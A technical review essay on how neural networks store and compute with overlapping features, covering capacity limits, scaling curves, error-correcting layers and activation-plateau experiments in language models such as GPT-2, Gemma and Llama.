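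For 32 neurons, 32 variables and 32 clauses, the count gives two code neurons per clause, which is almost exactly what the trained networks had. At all three network sizes, errors began when the average number of code neurons per clause fell below a value between 1.5 and 2. The errors closely followed the number of clauses with no code neuron.

The reported errors accumulate as more clauses lose their codes, and the networks tolerate a few clauses without one. This loss is more gradual than the paper suggests when it concludes that the network has no "Plan B" once the codes no longer fit. The networks also make more use of neurons with three positive weights and one negative, which the paper itself describes as an approximation to the better pattern.

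The packing limit isn't strict either. It assumes that clauses rarely share positive weights, but with 64 clauses of four variables each, an average variable appears in eight clauses. Even random signs would give each clause one code neuron on average in the 32-neuron network, regardless of the number of clauses. The packing formula, however, predicts fewer than one per clause beyond 64 clauses. Adding clauses also creates more inputs that almost satisfy the Boolean formula, so the task may get harder. Packing is still a good explanation for when the errors start, but the experiments didn't separate it from these other changes.

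These networks started to fail before they computed many more clauses than they had neurons, though in theory networks can compute far more. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that a network with a fixed number of layers can compute at most about $d^2/\log d$ pairwise ANDs if it must be able to handle any choice and order of pairs. The limit arises because specifying c outputs in a particular order takes about c log c bits, and a few d-by-d weight matrices of limited precision hold only about d² bits. Storage has no such limit, since the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with d. The proof shows that networks must fail on some sets of functions beyond the limit, but not how quickly the average error grows.

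### Many small cliffs can make a smooth curve

Decoding therefore fails suddenly when too many features are active and the decoder has to get the whole set right. Trained networks have mostly degraded gradually when their storage or computation was overloaded. But the total can change gradually even when individual features change abruptly. In the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained with weight decay, nearly every feature direction had a length close to either 0 or 1. Widening such a network adds features one after another, from common to rare, and each lowers the loss in proportion to its frequency. The steps get smaller, so the total loss looks smooth.

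Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tested the same idea on skills. They trained networks on 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The frequency of the i-th subtask was proportional to $1/i^{1.4}$. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, once network size or the amount of data passed a rough threshold, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result for training time in a two-layer network.

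If unequal frequencies make the loss gradual, a large group of equally frequent items could make it sudden again. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies, all equally common, into ordinary web text. As model size increased, the share of biographical facts a model could recall stayed near zero and then quickly rose above 60%. More training didn't remove the threshold. When biographies made up a fifth of its data, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times.

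Gu and colleagues attribute this to how a model allocates limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss more by learning web text, and all the biographies become worth learning at about the same point. Consistent with this, models recalled more biographies when the researchers used only a random subset, which made each remaining biography more frequent. But equal frequency isn't enough to cause a cliff. The equally frequent features that Guo and colleagues studied entered gradually, and earlier work found that models trained only on biographies store an amount of knowledge proportional to their size. The cliff seems to require competing data that lowers loss more and keeps out all the biographies at first.

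The idea that smooth loss curves average over many small cliffs is only an inference for language models in general. When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting such a token takes several skills, which would fit their theory but also makes it harder to test. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples by how their loss changed and found abrupt improvements that the average conceals, but these occurred during training, not as a model ran out of capacity.

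Strong superposition offers an explanation that involves no abrupt changes, because every overlap shrinks a little as the layer gets wider. If Liu and colleagues are right that language models are in this regime, averaging over abrupt changes may be the less important cause. Under the averaging explanation, a single rare feature should appear suddenly at some width as models get wider, whereas under strong superposition it should be there all along and become steadily easier to read.

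## Whether networks correct errors as they compute

A receiver decodes a message once, at the end of the channel, but a transformer reads its stored features, computes new ones from them and stores the results in overlapping directions at each layer. The errors caused by interference can then grow exponentially. An error that starts at 0.01 and doubles at every layer exceeds 0.5 after six layers.

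### Computing with overlapping features

Hänni and colleagues begin with a single layer that receives m yes-or-no features, at most k of them active, and has to compute the AND of every pair. One neuron per pair would be enough, but 1,000 features would then require 499,500 neurons.

Their layer needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron takes input from a small random set of features, with a weight of 1 on each, and has a bias of −1, so it is active whenever at least two of its features are. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that take input from both features 1 and 2 gives an estimate of the AND of those features. With 10,000 neurons that each take input from 5% of the features, features 1 and 2 have about 25 neurons in common. If only these two features are active, all 25 neurons output 1, so the average is 1. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, only about one in twenty of those neurons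 responds, so the average is about 0.05 when it should be 0. Each further active feature adds about 0.05, so the method works only if few features are active.

For a given accuracy, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m if each input feature has its own dimension. If the input features share dimensions, each neuron also picks up interference between them, and the number of neurons has to grow roughly as $m^{2/3}$.

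A wide enough layer with random, untrained weights also makes all these ANDs available to a linear readout. So a linear probe may find a feature that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this explains why probes can find arbitrary combinations of concepts in language models.

Computation also requires more accuracy than decoding. Decoding succeeds if each reading falls on the correct side of its threshold. But Hänni and colleagues prove that the next layer may be unable to compute even an AND from the readings if only a tiny gap separates those for "present" from those for "absent". They therefore require every reading to be within a fixed error of 0 or 1, and a network with many layers has to restore that accuracy repeatedly.

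### A layer that rounds

Their correction layer assigns each feature a random set of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ neurons, with a random sign for each. It then works in three steps:

1. Read every feature with its linear readout.
2. Add each reading, with the appropriate sign, to that feature's neurons.
3. Round each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

A few ReLUs can do the rounding. The function

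$$3\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{3}) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{2}{3})$$

is 0 for x up to 1/3 and 1 for x from 2/3 upwards. Several copies added together form a staircase that is flat around each whole number. This is the digital repeater again, so it requires discrete features. Between the flat parts the staircase is steep, and there it triples an error instead of removing it.

Rounding works as long as no neuron's total is off by more than 1/3. Each neuron adds up readings from about $m/\sqrt{dk}$ features, which is 100 for $m = 20{,}000$ features in $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions with $k = 4$ active. If each reading is off by 0.02 with a random sign, the total is typically off by 0.2, which rounding usually removes. With a million features, each neuron would add up readings from 5,000 of them, the total would typically be off by about 1.4, and rounding would often produce the wrong whole number.

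Some error remains even when the rounding succeeds, because two active features can share a neuron. In the example with 20,000 features, each feature has 50 neurons and typically loses about one of them to such a collision, so its next reading is off by about 0.02. That is as large as the incoming error, so a layer of this size does not reduce the error.

In the theorem, as d grows with k fixed, the leftover error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, while the layer can tolerate incoming error of order $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{m}$. If m grows in proportion to d, the tolerable error shrinks only as $d^{-1/4}$, so a wide enough layer removes more error than it leaves behind. If m grows as $d^{1.5}$, both shrink at the same rate, and the correction would fail if the number of features grew any faster.

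A network of width d can emulate a logical circuit with about $d^{1.5}$ features at each step, ignoring logarithmic factors, by alternating layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. For d = 4,096, that is about 262,000 features. The circuit can have any number of steps up to a power of its width. The proof allows failure on a negligible fraction of inputs and assumes that fewer than $d^{1/3}$ features, or 16 at this width, are active at every step. It therefore shows that correction can work in principle, but it doesn't describe a mechanism that a language model could use at its actual size.

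### The cost of computing rather than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, avoid the build-up of errors in another way. Their network computes any chosen list of pairwise ANDs exactly, so it can feed the results into another round without correcting them. For c ANDs it needs about $\sqrt{c}\log c$ neurons. In the case they consider most realistic, where each input feature affects only a few outputs, the network routes the inputs of each AND to a group of neurons assigned to that AND. (Small trained networks have since turned out to learn codes of this kind for logical formulas.)

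Exact computation takes far more resources when many features are active. Adler and Shavit assume a small fixed number of active features, and their extension to $k$ active features multiplies the resources needed by about $k\,2^k \log m$. For ten active features, $k\,2^k$ alone is about 10,000.

They also prove that their network is close to the best possible. The earlier limit of about $d^2/\log d$ computed features holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, even if the network may give wrong answers on some inputs. The single layer that computes all pairwise ANDs doesn't contradict this limit, though it seems to exceed it, because whoever reads the layer chooses the pairs, so the layer doesn't have to store that choice.

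Coding theory has no counterpart to this limit, because the receiver only has to identify the message. A layer can store exponentially many features, so the number of directions that fit into it is a poor guide to how many features it can compute with. Adler and Shavit argue that the number of parameters is a better guide.

### A memory network that decodes

In *Bipartite expander Hopfield networks as self-decoding high-capacity error correcting codes*, Chaudhuri and Fiete (2019) designed a network that corrects errors in the full coding-theory sense. It is a Hopfield network, a classic model of memory in which on-off neurons update one at a time. No update raises a quantity called the energy, so the network settles into a stable state. These stable states are its memories. An ordinary Hopfield network with N neurons can store only about N patterns of the user's choice, while a good code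 has exponentially many codewords.

A network can fail to correct errors even if every codeword is stable. The 16 codewords of Hamming's seven-bit code satisfy three checks, each of which requires an even number of ones among four of the bits. If the network's energy is the number of failed checks, the codewords are exactly the states with the lowest energy. If the first bit of a codeword flips and two checks fail, flipping it back repairs both. But flipping the third, fifth or seventh bit also lowers the energy, because it leaves only one check failing. The network has no way to select the correct move from these four, and for longer Hamming codes it almost always ends up at a wrong codeword.

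Chaudhuri and Fiete solve this with an expander graph, a sparse pattern of connections in which the neurons in any small set share almost no checks. Each check is a small group of neurons that compete to impose one of the permitted patterns. If a few neurons flip, most of the checks on each of them fail, while few of the checks on a correct neuron do, so simple local updates can find the errors.

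With 1,000 input neurons and 950 checks, the network has about $2^{50}$, or $10^{15}$, stable states. Networks of this kind can correct errors in a fixed fraction of their neurons at any size. In simulations, increasing the number of flipped neurons caused a sharper change from success to failure in larger networks, as coding theory predicts.

A network of simple neurons can decode an error-correcting code, but Chaudhuri and Fiete had to build the network's connections around the code. Its stable states are those that satisfy the code's checks, not patterns that anyone chose. The network also only restores its state, and it can keep updating until it settles. A transformer applies each layer once, and most layers have to change the message as well as preserve it.

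### Plateaus around natural activations

If trained language models correct errors, small changes to their activations should hardly affect later layers until some feature crosses a threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for this pattern, which they call an activation plateau, in the smallest GPT-2 model. They rotated an activation from an early layer in a random direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees when the starting activation came from real text, but began to change immediately when it was a random vector with the same mean and covariance.

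Error correction would explain the plateaus. A random perturbation changes each of thousands of inactive features only slightly, so each stays below its threshold. But Heimersheim acknowledged that GPT-2 might behave strangely on activations that never occur naturally, and Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus weak evidence.

A more specific prediction is that a push towards a feature should leave the plateau sooner than a random push, because it concentrates on fewer features. In the first experiments, pushes towards another real activation did leave the plateau sooner. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) cited both results as evidence that the model suppresses noise. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then introduced a better random baseline. Compared with this baseline, directions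 from sparse autoencoders had larger or smaller effects depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at once. Heimersheim has since said that baseline effects may largely explain the original difference.

In later experiments on GPT-2 Large, each additional layer between the change and the measurement makes the plateaus flatter and their edges sharper. Holding the MLP outputs constant removes the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant makes little difference. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute the effect mainly to the MLPs. A gradual process in the MLPs is consistent with repeated correction, but also with almost any other explanation, since MLPs do much of a transformer's nonlinear processing. For some pairs of texts there is no plateau, and the output changes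 at a steady rate as the activation moves from one text's value to the other's.

### Single directions compared with mixtures

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, by da Silva and Heimersheim, uses a more demanding test, which compares a push along one candidate feature direction with an equally large push along a mixture of two. If each feature has its own threshold, the mixture should have less effect because it moves each feature less.

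The perturbation again rotates an activation without changing its length:

$$h(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,h + \sin(\alpha)\,\|h\|\,u$$

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to h. Da Silva and Heimersheim apply this to the last token of short texts, normally at layer 2, and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves from its unperturbed value. They take the median over 30 texts. The plateau ends at the angle where this distance reaches a threshold, which they set at half the maximum distance for whichever of the two single directions has the smaller maximum.

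They model the response to a push v as

$$R(v) = F\left(\sum_i s_i\,|w_i \cdot v|^p\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the model's sensitivity to feature i and F converts the sum into a response. The exponent p determines how mixtures compare with single directions. Suppose a push of size 1 along either of two perpendicular directions is just enough to end the plateau. A mixture with components x and y then ends it when

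$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

For p = 2 the curve is a circle, so every mixture needs a push of the same size as a single direction does. As p increases, the curve bulges outwards towards a square, on which the plateau ends only when one component reaches 1 by itself. In an even mixture of size r, both components are $r/\sqrt{2}$, so the plateau ends at $r = 2^{1/2-1/p}$. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs a push about 5% larger than a single direction does, compared with 41% larger if the thresholds were fully independent.

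With an exponent of 2, at most d directions can stand out. The sum is then $v^\top A v$ for a d-by-d matrix A, which has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and every direction's sensitivity is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. In the triangle with equal sensitivities, a push of length 1 along $w_1$ gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5. A push of the same length perpendicular to $w_1$ isn't along any feature direction, but it gives 0 + 3/4 + 3/4, which is also 1.5. An exponent above 2 removes this limit, although it doesn't guarantee that all the features stand out.

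Da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of candidate feature direction with three kinds of control:

- Contrastive directions are average differences between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions cover concepts like gender and tense, ten natural languages and nine programming languages.
- MELBO directions come from a search for pushes that change later activations as much as possible.
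- Sparse autoencoder directions are those of the 33 most active features in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B.
- The controls are random directions, the principal components of the activations, and average differences between randomly paired texts. This last control is the strictest, because it resembles the contrastive directions in everything except a shared concept.

The results for Gemma-2-9B were as follows. The last column converts the mean exponent into the extra push that an even mixture needs.

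| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

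The contrastive result is the most convincing. It also held in five other models, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, and when the researchers varied the layers, text source, threshold and response measure. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. Rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered the exponent to about 2.0. The MELBO result is weaker, since its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the strictest control's interval.

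These effects are small, which may be partly because the candidate directions are inaccurate. Da Silva and Heimersheim ran the same test on a toy network that uses 1,024 neurons to remove noise from between 4,096 and 16,384 yes-or-no features. Along the true feature directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. In one example, pushes along single features left the plateau at a size of 4.1 to 4.3, compared with 4.7 for an even mixture and 5.9 for random directions. When the test directions had an overlap of only about 0.8 with the true ones, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The true exponents in language models could therefore be considerably higher than the measured ones.

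The toy network shows that the test can detect error correction where it exists, but not that only error correction produces exponents above 2. A network that uses thresholds to compute new features could presumably respond the same way without correcting errors. Da Silva and Heimersheim also searched for directions with high exponents, and in preliminary experiments found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

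The fit for p also assumes that all the other features contribute almost nothing to the response. With a million random directions of equal sensitivity in 4,096 dimensions and p = 2.3, a rough calculation puts their combined contribution at about 80 times that of the feature being pushed. Single directions and mixtures would then be almost impossible to tell apart. Since the experiment did find a difference, the tested directions may have much more influence than typical features, fewer features may matter at that layer, or the true exponent may be higher. In any of these cases, the result is hard to extend from 33 prominent concepts to a million obscure ones.

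### Basins that attract activations

Da Silva and Heimersheim offer two other explanations for plateaus. Training may have made the model robust in some general way unrelated to superposition. Or natural activations may lie on a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and later layers may return slightly displaced activations to that surface. Neither explanation requires the network to treat features separately. Both would still have to account for the difference between candidate directions and controls, but that difference could reflect the shape of the surface.

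Finlayson and colleagues found evidence that fits the second explanation well. They pass a circle of activations through several layers of a model and measure where neighbouring points move apart or closer together. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, natural activations lie in basins, regions where the layers stretch the space relatively little. On a circle through two natural activations, a barrier of strong stretching separates their basins. Two synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones usually share a single basin. Barrier height alone distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones almost perfectly, with scores between 0.938 and 0.996, where guessing gives 0.5.

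Natural activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, while synthetic ones shrink at many layers. After more layers, the synthetic activations grow at nearly the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the model gradually moves unnatural activations into natural regions. But a random synthetic activation has no correct message to recover, and its growth rate can become normal even if its content is meaningless.

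In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct did not recover after its activation was moved into the wrong basin. The model normally answers harmless questions, such as why the sky is blue. Finlayson and colleagues moved the activation at the first token of the response into the basin associated with refusals. The model then refused to answer, and the activations at the following tokens fell into the refusal basin too. The model ended up in a state that was natural for it but wrong for the request, much as a decoder can output a valid but wrong codeword when there are too many errors.

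Basins also affect what a model writes. Adding a fixed vector to activations from English text can make Llama produce Chinese characters. Adjusting the vector's strength so that each activation landed in the Chinese basin worked slightly better than using a single carefully tuned strength. On text from outside the tuning data, it raised the share of tokens in Chinese from 74.8% to 77.9% and lowered the share that clearly weren't Chinese from 8.2% to 6.6%. However, a basin for "Chinese text" is much broader than a codeword. It contains activations for many different passages, so adding a vector could change which passage an activation represents without moving it out of the basin.

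### Layers that counteract each other

A disturbance in the residual stream persists unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2025) reports cancellation of this general kind in five of seven major open model families. Adjacent layers systematically counteracted part of each other's output on nearly all tokens in varied texts. The effect was strongest on punctuation and numbers, and its strength depended on what the preceding layer had written. It developed during training, so it isn't just a consequence of the architecture.

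Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. For example, one layer might write both the financial and the geographical meaning of "bank", and the next might remove the one that doesn't fit the context. This differs from correcting interference, because the removed meaning was a reasonable candidate that an earlier layer wrote as part of its computation, whereas interference is a false reading caused by overlapping directions. The later layer counteracts the earlier one only in a small subspace and strengthens other parts of the activation. If interference were the main target, one might expect cancellation across many more directions, because interference affects nearly every readout.

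The two could still be hard to distinguish in practice, because a false reading of "bank" caused by overlap and a mistaken guess about its meaning might give the next layer the same input. A mechanism that removes one could also remove the other. Patrawala and colleagues also think counteraction helps explain why small pushes often fail to change a model's behaviour, which connects counteraction to plateaus.

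### Returning to the right values

In coding theory, correction means recovering the message that was sent. The equivalent for a network would be that features can be read more accurately from a later layer than from an earlier one. A network can reach a plausible activation without correcting the error, as the refusal experiment shows. Its output can also stay unchanged while the error remains, because later layers may never read the disturbed part of the activation. Natural activations also grow from layer to layer, so even a disturbance that no layer changes becomes a smaller fraction of the activation.

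The plateau experiments come closer to this standard than the other evidence. Da Silva and Heimersheim compare each perturbed run with the same model's unperturbed run on the same text. On the plateau, the late activations stay close to those from the unperturbed run, not just to some natural activations. The model therefore limits the effect of small artificial disturbances, at least for the texts and layers they tested.

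But the unperturbed run already contains interference from the network's own features, so it isn't equivalent to the original message. If feature A always produces a false reading of 0.2 for feature B, that error is present in both runs, and comparing them can't show whether later layers remove it. A model could have wide plateaus and still pass all of this interference on to the next layer.

A direct test for error correction requires known feature values. Researchers could train a small transformer to perform a multi-step computation on more yes-or-no features than it has dimensions, then compare the readings at each layer with the true values. If the network corrects errors, readings of features that persist from one layer to the next should move closer to 0 or 1, including on inputs with no added disturbance. The toy network of da Silva and Heimersheim has known features, but they chose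 its weights at random and tuned only two numbers, so it can't show that training produces correction.

A test in a language model could start with pairs of unrelated features whose directions overlap. When only one feature is present, a linear readout of the other should give a small false reading. The test would measure whether this false reading shrinks faster over the next few layers than the true one. It should leave out features that often occur together, because interference between them can be constructive, and removing it would not help the model.

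If a model corrects errors in yes-or-no features, a small push along the direction for "this text is in French" should fade when the text is in English. The same push along the direction for a graded feature, which represents a quantity, should persist because the model can't distinguish it from a real change in that quantity. If both pushes faded equally, general robustness or a return to the natural surface would explain this better than correction of individual features.
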